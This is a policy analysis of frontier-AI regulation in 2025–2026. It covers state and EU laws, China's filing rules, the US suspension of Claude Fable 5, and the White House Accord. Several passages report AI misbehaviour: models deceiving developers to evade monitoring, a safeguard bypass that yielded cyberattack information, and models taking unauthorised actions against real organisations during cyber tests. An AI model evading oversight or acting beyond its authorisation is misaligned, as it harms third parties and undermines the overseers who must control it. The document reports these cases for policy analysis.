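Some developers can avoid the grid. Kern reports that many of the Texas projects under construction have their own power. For example, a Chevron plant will supply Microsoft without a grid connection. According to Freedom Bunker, Goldman expects on-site generation to supply a quarter of all data centres by 2030. Gas-fired plants still need air-pollution permits, so environmental agencies can stop some projects that grid operators can't. A developer can also look for a site in another county or US state.

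### What local authorities can do that others can't

A 300 MW data centre is nearly impossible to hide because it needs large buildings, cooling equipment, and either heavy power lines or its own power station. Neighbours notice these long before any chips arrive. A zoning board can refuse a permit without understanding how a model works or judging a company's safety tests. The developer then can't build there, regardless of the quality of its safety framework.

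Citizens can also act without waiting for Congress. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, campaigners needed 212 valid signatures to put a ban on data centres on the ballot. They collected 229, and about 77% of voters supported the ban. Ordinary people have no comparable way to stop a company from training or releasing a model. But local voters decide based on local concerns such as noise and tax revenue, so they may block a data centre that would serve hospitals and approve one for a reckless AI developer.

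The information that energy regulators collect could be more useful for AI safety than the limits they set. Texas asks for each project's owner and expected peak electricity use. An official can divide the peak figure by 1.5 kilowatts to estimate how many H100-class chips the site could hold. Inspectors who wanted to monitor large training runs would need a list of such sites, although electricity use alone can't show what the chips are doing.

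A legislature could also require a data centre to show that its main users have passed an independent safety audit before it connects to the grid. None of the state or local measures in the table does this. A utility regulator could enforce the requirement without knowing about AI, if qualified auditors did the checking. But the requirement would almost certainly need a new law. In August, Texas regulators conceded to state legislators that they had no explicit authority even over data centres' water use and noise, according to Mondaq's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026).

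## What do existing frontier AI laws require?

Chip and energy rules limit the resources AI developers can use. The European Union and three US states have also passed laws on how developers must manage the catastrophic risks of their models. These laws draw heavily on the safety frameworks companies were already writing.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places only four special duties on developers of the most capable models. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A Code of Practice written by independent experts gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it obeys the Act, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter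 on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The state laws share most of their wording. The table follows the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European deadlines come from CSIS, and the penalties come from Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

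| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or that the AI Office designates | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California |
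| Framework duty | Signatories of the Code write and follow one | Write, publish and follow one | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York |
| Audits | Outside evaluation of models under the Code, with exceptions | None; developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators | As in California | Yearly independent audit of compliance |
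| Internal deployment | Purely internal use largely exempt | Framework must cover it; confidential summaries, normally every three months | As in California | As in California |
| Power to stop a model | Commission can restrict a model's access to the market | None | None based on danger | None based on danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in New York |

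CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline, but the bill that the legislature sent to the governor sets 72 hours.

A short deadline matters little if few events count as incidents. The state laws recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, causes actual harm
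- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a model breaks into another company's computers and nobody gets hurt, the developer probably has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer. The European Code is broader, requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten, and harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment within fifteen.

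### From company practice to law

The California and New York laws both include a finding that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers were giving the public consistent and sufficient information. Legislators therefore made the leading companies' practice compulsory for every large developer.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025) and called it a blueprint for other US states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York's legislators had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that replaced much of its text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute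 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California found a version that most of the industry could accept, other legislatures moved towards it and dropped their more demanding proposals.

| Duty | Bill that contained it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
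| Be able to shut a model down fully | California's SB 1047 | Fell with the veto; absent from the later state bills |
| Check the identity of customers who rent computing power for training | SB 1047 | Fell with the veto |
| Withhold a model whose risk is too high | Early RAISE bill | Legislators removed it |
| Submit to outside evaluation | Early RAISE bill; SB 53 from July 2025 | Legislators removed it from both |
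| Let the attorney general propose adding smaller developers | Early SB 53 | Legislators removed it |

Illinois is the main exception to this pattern. Its governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, which requires an audit, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). By then the political mood had changed. In April, Anthropic had restricted access to its model Mythos because it could find software vulnerabilities, and CSIS writes that this greatly increased even the Trump administration's concern about safety. A proposal that fails in one year can therefore pass in another, so the pattern up to 2025 is weak evidence of what legislators would accept after a serious incident.

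### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to be able to promptly stop the training and every copy of the model under its control. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for repeat violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the maximum first fine would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

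Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, and OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found it too burdensome at the time. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it focused on large models although smaller ones might be as dangerous.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and imposes most of its duties only on developers with high revenue. His stated objection to SB 1047 therefore applies even more strongly to SB 53. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the cost to the industry also influenced him, since SB 53 requires much less of developers.

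SB 1047's shutdown duty wouldn't have covered stolen or downloaded copies of a model, which a developer can't switch off. But a working off switch would have been useful for the agents that companies run on their own computers, where several of the incidents of 2026 began. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they respond to critical safety incidents. They may promise a shutdown in that description, but the act doesn't require them to.

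The lack of a legal duty to withhold a dangerous model may matter more. Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public, but CSIS points out that no authority could have forced it to withhold the model, and another company might have released it for commercial reasons.

### What changes when a framework becomes compulsory

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of internal use. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework, fails to report an incident or publishes a misleading account of its compliance.

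The act doesn't say how high a threshold may be or how strong a safeguard must be. The government can fine a developer for ignoring its own framework, but the developer may weaken that framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic could therefore have removed its pledge to pause even from a legally required framework, as long as it explained the change.

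Penalizing companies for broken promises also gives their lawyers a reason to make the promises vaguer. A company can now be fined for breaking a firm promise to halt training at a certain threshold, while the "may consider" wording already common in company frameworks carries almost no risk. New York's requirement for detail may help a little. The state's RAISE Act office, within the Department of Financial Services, can also issue regulations and may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could respond to vague frameworks without a new statute.

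Fines of $1 million or $3 million are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes and $3 million in about half an hour. The maximum European fine for the same company is 3% of its turnover, or $1.5 billion. The chance of escaping a fine also weakens the deterrent, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. If a company has a one-in-four chance of having to pay $3 million, the expected cost is $750,000, which it could easily recover by releasing a successful product one day earlier.

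The state penalties are somewhat stronger than this for two reasons. They apply "per violation", and the acts don't explain how to count violations, so a prosecutor might claim many at once. A lawsuit would also let the attorney general demand internal documents, and their publication could cost a company more than the fine.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which are part of California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for them. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its own compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, alongside its Preparedness Framework.

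Keeping two documents has a legitimate purpose, since a company might stop publishing ambitious goals if they all became legally binding. But readers may assume the better-known voluntary policy is the enforceable one.

The separation may also protect companies less than it appears to. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented technical and organisational protocols to manage catastrophic risk, and an attorney general could argue that a voluntary policy meets that definition. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that claims to follow its voluntary policy when it doesn't could therefore break the law. The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

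In an early dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards that its older Preparedness Framework required at the High level for cyberattack. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it was complying with the law. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether it had broken that promise. A company that writes its own rules can create such ambiguity even by accident.

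### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can demand technical documents, evaluate a model, order corrective steps and impose fines. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have a transition period, so the AI Office can't yet enforce every duty for every model.

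The Commission sent its first requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set asked about security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq, a second set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

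It is not entirely clear whether companies had to answer these requests. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine whether or not it had to answer.

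In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies. Arab48 stresses that a request doesn't mean a company has done anything wrong. A request can be the first step toward restricting a model's sale, but each step takes time, so the Commission could still be waiting for answers about a model when its successor comes out.

Outsiders will find it harder to follow the enforcement of SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor anonymised figures each year on the incidents it has reviewed. The figures will roughly indicate how many incidents developers considered serious enough to report, but not which developers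 had them. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### China's filing system

China regulates AI services mainly through filing. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this works much like a licence, because regulators can delay the launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 346 completed filings by the end of March 2025.

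A 2024 technical standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Critics say Western frameworks lack numerical limits like these. But most of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights, so a model could pass without anyone testing whether it helps to make a biological weapon.

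The Interim Measures also exempt research and development that doesn't offer a service to the public in China, so they don't cover internal deployment. Unlike California's law, they don't require companies to publish a framework on catastrophic risk. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but it is only guidance. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024, and DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 goes further than most. Chinese regulators therefore have more power than American states to stop a public service, but they leave managing catastrophic risk more to companies.

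### Developers outside the thresholds

The state laws cover few companies, and outsiders can't be sure which, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. In May 2026, Epoch AI's list of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP contained only xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that SB 53's main duties would in practice apply only to those two developers. But Anthropic had already written a compliance framework for the act, so it evidently expected to be covered. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed its required disclosure statement, which should resolve some of the uncertainty.

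The acts have another gap for developers with little revenue. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model while having almost no sales. It would have to publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. All three acts also limit their penalties to large developers, so they set no fine for such a start-up if it fails to report an incident.

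Defenders of high thresholds usually argue that they spare small companies the paperwork, and that most of the danger comes from the few developers with the most computing power. This argument is reasonable for now, but it weakens as training becomes more efficient. The European AI Office can respond by designating individual models, but California's technology department can only recommend new definitions, which legislators must then enact.

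### Paperwork and audits

Critics also complain that these laws produce documents instead of safety. A company could comply fully with SB 53, for example, by publishing a weak framework and following it. CSIS partly agrees with the critics. It finds that the state bills moved from substantive duties towards disclosure, and it doubts that legal mandates alone will protect the public while it is unclear how well many safeguards work.

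From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework and met the act's other transparency duties. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and signs a report, which the company publishes with redactions within 30 days.

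An audit like this would be good at finding a skipped test or an executive who lacks the authority the framework gives her. It wouldn't establish whether the company's tests were any good, because the auditor compares its conduct with its own promises and the act's procedures. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. CSIS worries that duties for evaluators could discourage independent researchers from doing this work, but the enacted penalties apply only to developers.

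The European Code deals more directly with the model, generally requiring signatories to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified experts. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act. Bengio, who led part of the drafting, argued that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The exceptions leave companies some discretion, but an evaluator who tests a model can discover a danger that its developer's framework doesn't mention.

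### A patchwork of state laws

Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois act as an addition to an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. The Trump administration also cites a patchwork as a reason to override state rules, and in December 2025 it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws have instead created a national standard in practice, because they are so similar and developers offer their models nationwide.

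The texts mostly support Davis Wright Tremaine. A developer can use one framework for all three US states and meet all their incident-reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must still send its reports to three agencies, file separate disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and pay its share of their administrative costs. These are small burdens for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The patchwork argument is stronger for AI laws in general, since legislators have introduced hundreds of bills on other AI subjects, and those bills have much less in common.

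New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. The statement just identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. A developer that fails to file it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus the fees it owes.

The state laws also allow for a federal standard. California and New York may accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of their own. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules require equivalent independent audits. Congress could override all three laws, and if it did so with a weaker standard, the Illinois audit requirement would end before the first audit had taken place.

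## How voluntary is cooperation with a government that can punish?

Congress had passed no federal law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026, so the Trump administration dealt with developers case by case. In June it invited them to show their models to the government before release. Ten days later it issued a directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. Cooperation on these terms lies between self-regulation and statute, because no law requires it but officials have other powers they can use against a company.

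### The executive order of 2 June

Trump rejected a draft executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR calls the version he signed on 2 June scaled back, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical. The best-known change cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

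The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyberattack abilities and design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. Because the test measures only cyber abilities, a model could give expert help with a biological weapon and still fall outside the definition.

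The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence, but that limit applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government. A developer that hands over its model therefore has no guarantee that officials won't act against it afterwards. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points out that the order includes no safe harbour to protect cooperating companies from penalties. BBB runs self-regulation programmes for other industries, so it has an interest in the subject.

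### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June, almost two months before the voluntary framework. Researchers at Amazon, which holds a stake in Anthropic, then got around Fable's safeguards and obtained information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The company's founder sits on Amazon's board.

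On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive requiring it to cut off access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day.

Officials had some reason to act quickly. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and in April Anthropic had restricted an earlier Mythos model because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. If the technique had unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, a long investigation would have given attackers weeks to use it. But the government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so much of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from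 Anthropic.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. It had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a method that unlocked its cyber abilities broadly. Anthropic conceded that someone probably would eventually. But it argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, frontier developers could hardly release anything. The company has an interest in calling the flaw minor, though outside testers could check its comparison with GPT-5.5.

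An export control was also poorly suited to this problem, since an American criminal could use the same bypass. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. Anthropic chose one to be sure of complying, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationalities. The ban on foreign employees could also have slowed the repair, if any of them worked on the safeguards.

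Two weeks of negotiations followed. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress". The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable became available again the next day.

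In exchange, Anthropic added filters that block more cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. Some users soon complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding tasks, and Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. It is hard to say whether the new filters made the public safer, because if Anthropic is right about other models, an attacker stopped by Fable could switch to one of them.

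The government had already punished Anthropic in February of that year, when the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June the complaint was that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. The first dispute may not have influenced the second, but a company in this position can't easily tell whether officials are judging its safeguards or its attitude toward the government.

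### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI negotiated with the government before widely releasing its three GPT-5.6 models in July. DeepLearning.AI's article calls the preview OpenAI gave officials "government-mandated", but Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the administration calls its order voluntary and that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Sam Altman called the process "very productive" and expected to learn how to improve it next time.

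These descriptions can be reconciled. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the Fable suspension had shown what could happen to a company that released a model and then alarmed officials. Because the White House neither approved nor refused the release, OpenAI had no formal decision to contest, and no official has to answer for allowing the release.

One of Axios's sources thought that an agreed scale for how serious it is when users bypass a model's safeguards could have prevented the export controls on Anthropic. An executive order under President Biden had required companies to share safety test results with the government, including results of tests for such bypasses, but Trump scrapped that requirement.

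In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The institute had switched off some safeguards and attributed the actions to a few connected behaviours. Even so, nobody had asked the models to act against real targets, so better filters wouldn't have dealt with the problem. The earlier dispute over Fable had been about people misusing a model.

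### An unpublished framework

On 4 August the administration presented its voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. They agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Nolan pieced together its main terms from press reports and people familiar with the process:

- It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one source said that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition.
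- Developers submit a model for up to 30 days, when it is almost ready for release.
- Officials from several agencies review it in a secure environment, and the developer's own employees have limited access in the meantime.
- It apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

The limit on employees' access may be the most useful term, because many safety rules don't cover internal deployment, and here the government would restrict it for up to a month. Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend, because it exempts the Chinese developers that worry Washington most, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. American developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

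Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook only companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do this work in public.

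A rough calculation helps show how strongly the threat of suspension pushes a company to take part. Suppose a full review delays a release by 30 days. Customers lost access to Fable for 19 days. If a day of suspension hurts the company three times as much as a day of waiting, because customers already depend on the model, a similar suspension is as bad as 19 × 3 = 57 days of waiting. On commercial grounds alone, the review is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of a suspension by more than 30 ÷ 57, or about 53 percentage points. If the company would have spent 20 of the 30 days on its own final tests anyway, the review adds only 10 days, and the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 57, or about 18 points.

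Anthropic's experience raises doubts about even the smaller figure, because the company had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and still received the directive three days after launch. But a company can't count on a suspension ending after 19 days, and fear of a longer one makes the review more attractive.

### Who can do the testing?

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the federal government. Its operating budget is $15 million, according to Axios. That is about 18% of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates CAISI needs to do its part of Trump's AI action plan. By comparison, Meta plans to spend $145 billion in 2026, or more than $16 million an hour.

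These figures understate the government's total capacity, because the NSA and other agencies also have technical staff. But Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that the government had "sidelined" CAISI, and that fewer than 1% of people with doctorates in AI go into government. The dispute over Fable depended on a technical question, whether the bypass gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. A well-staffed testing body might have settled that in days. Without one, officials have to rely more on the developer or its competitors, or be more cautious.

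### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The four promises in the table follow the accord's text as reproduced in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The deadlines come from a 3 December White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

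| Promise | What each company should do | Deadline | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Which findings should stop training or a release |
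| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | 31 December 2026 | Whom the team can overrule |
| External auditor | Let an independent outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, and whether the public sees the findings |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Meet by 31 January 2027 | What happens if management resists |

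The promise on internal controls covers training as well as deployment, so it addresses incidents that happen before release. Taken literally, the word "ensure" also makes it very demanding. By early August, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so at least three signatories would already have fallen short. But the Accord sets no capability thresholds, and a company can meet all four promises without ever pausing.

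The internal team adds the least. Many developers already have internal safety teams, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Such a team is useful only if its members can report bad news safely, and the Accord does not protect them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers within days of signing the Accord.

An external auditor would see things that no outsider can see now. But, like the auditors that Illinois will require, it would only hold the company to its own standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. It also lacks Illinois's rules on financial independence and publication. California laws signed in October create a process for validating AI auditors, which may help supply qualified people.

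With a committee of independent directors, the auditor could report to someone other than the chief executive. The committee's power depends on who controls the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholders' votes and can replace directors who displease him.

The commitments companies made at the White House in 2023 included public reporting, but none of the Accord's four promises requires it, so researchers will have less to score. The Accord's dates do make some of it easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

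### Who would enforce it?

According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It is also unclear whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, citing the news site Semafor, but the White House's wording is that companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses a date.

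The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could penalize AI developers indirectly. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The commission has already acted against smaller companies, such as DoNotPay, for unsupported claims about their AI products. If a developer falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, the FTC could argue that the announcement deceived customers. A company that honestly described weak controls would be much harder to penalize this way.

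Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It is also considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. Members of the task force negotiated the Accord's deadlines with the companies.

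Ferguson's two roles give the task force some leverage the Accord lacks, but they also give companies a reason to say less. An executive who describes a failed safeguard to the task force may be handing evidence to the official investigating her company. American aviation avoids this problem by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which can't punish them.

### Two international pledges

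In November, several governments and companies endorsed a non-binding declaration led by France. Global News lists Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain among the governments, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere among the companies. They promised to work on a public repository of non-sensitive information from AI risk assessments, in a standard format so readers can compare models. They also promised "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and failures of control.

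The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, coordinated the text. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) summarises the ten principles. One requires rigorous tests of abilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, and another keeps humans responsible for decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or freedom. The others cover topics such as honesty, education, fulfilling work and the environment.

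| | What an outsider could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Whether each company has an auditor, a team and a board committee by the stated dates | Public findings; a penalty |
| France-led declaration | Whether the repository exists, who contributes, and whether the entries are comparable | A penalty; warnings may stay confidential |
| Dumfries House Principles | Whether a company reports tests of dangerous abilities, and whether a person makes the listed decisions | A standard for "rigorous"; a penalty |

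The repository would be the most useful of these if governments and companies built it. Each developer now measures dangerous abilities in its own way, and a common format would make weak or missing tests much easier to spot. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's content but it would never work without regulators to follow up.

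The Dumfries House text adds little that anyone can check, and its drafters explicitly didn't try to prescribe a system of regulation. Its value may be diplomatic, because companies that have publicly accepted human control as a principle will find it harder to oppose that principle in an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at a summit in Manchester that November, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

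### Speed at the price of fairness

The American approach was fast. The government acted three days after Fable's release and reversed itself within three weeks. The European Commission sent developers its first requests for information in August and was still reviewing the replies in October. Bargaining also let American officials adjust their response in ways that a statute fixing every step in advance might have prevented. For instance, they allowed some government organisations to use Mythos 5 before anyone else.

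But the same freedom allows officials to treat similar companies differently. If Anthropic's account is right, the government forced Fable off the market while GPT-5.5, which could find the same vulnerabilities, stayed on sale. Only a handful of companies, according to Nolan's source, were present when officials discussed the August framework, so smaller developers have to guess at rules that their largest competitors have heard explained.

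Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities the government fears most. These risks don't justify hiding which kinds of model the framework covers or who reviews the models. They also don't justify withholding specific reasons from a company when a directive stops it from selling its product, since officials can share classified details with employees who have security clearances.

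A company that thinks officials have made a mistake also has few ways to challenge them. The main American export-control statute exempts most decisions from the court review that ordinarily applies to federal agencies. A lawsuit would in any case take far longer than the 18 days the directive lasted, so Anthropic had good reason to negotiate even if it believed the government was wrong. Such a mistake harms the company and its customers, but not the officials who made it.

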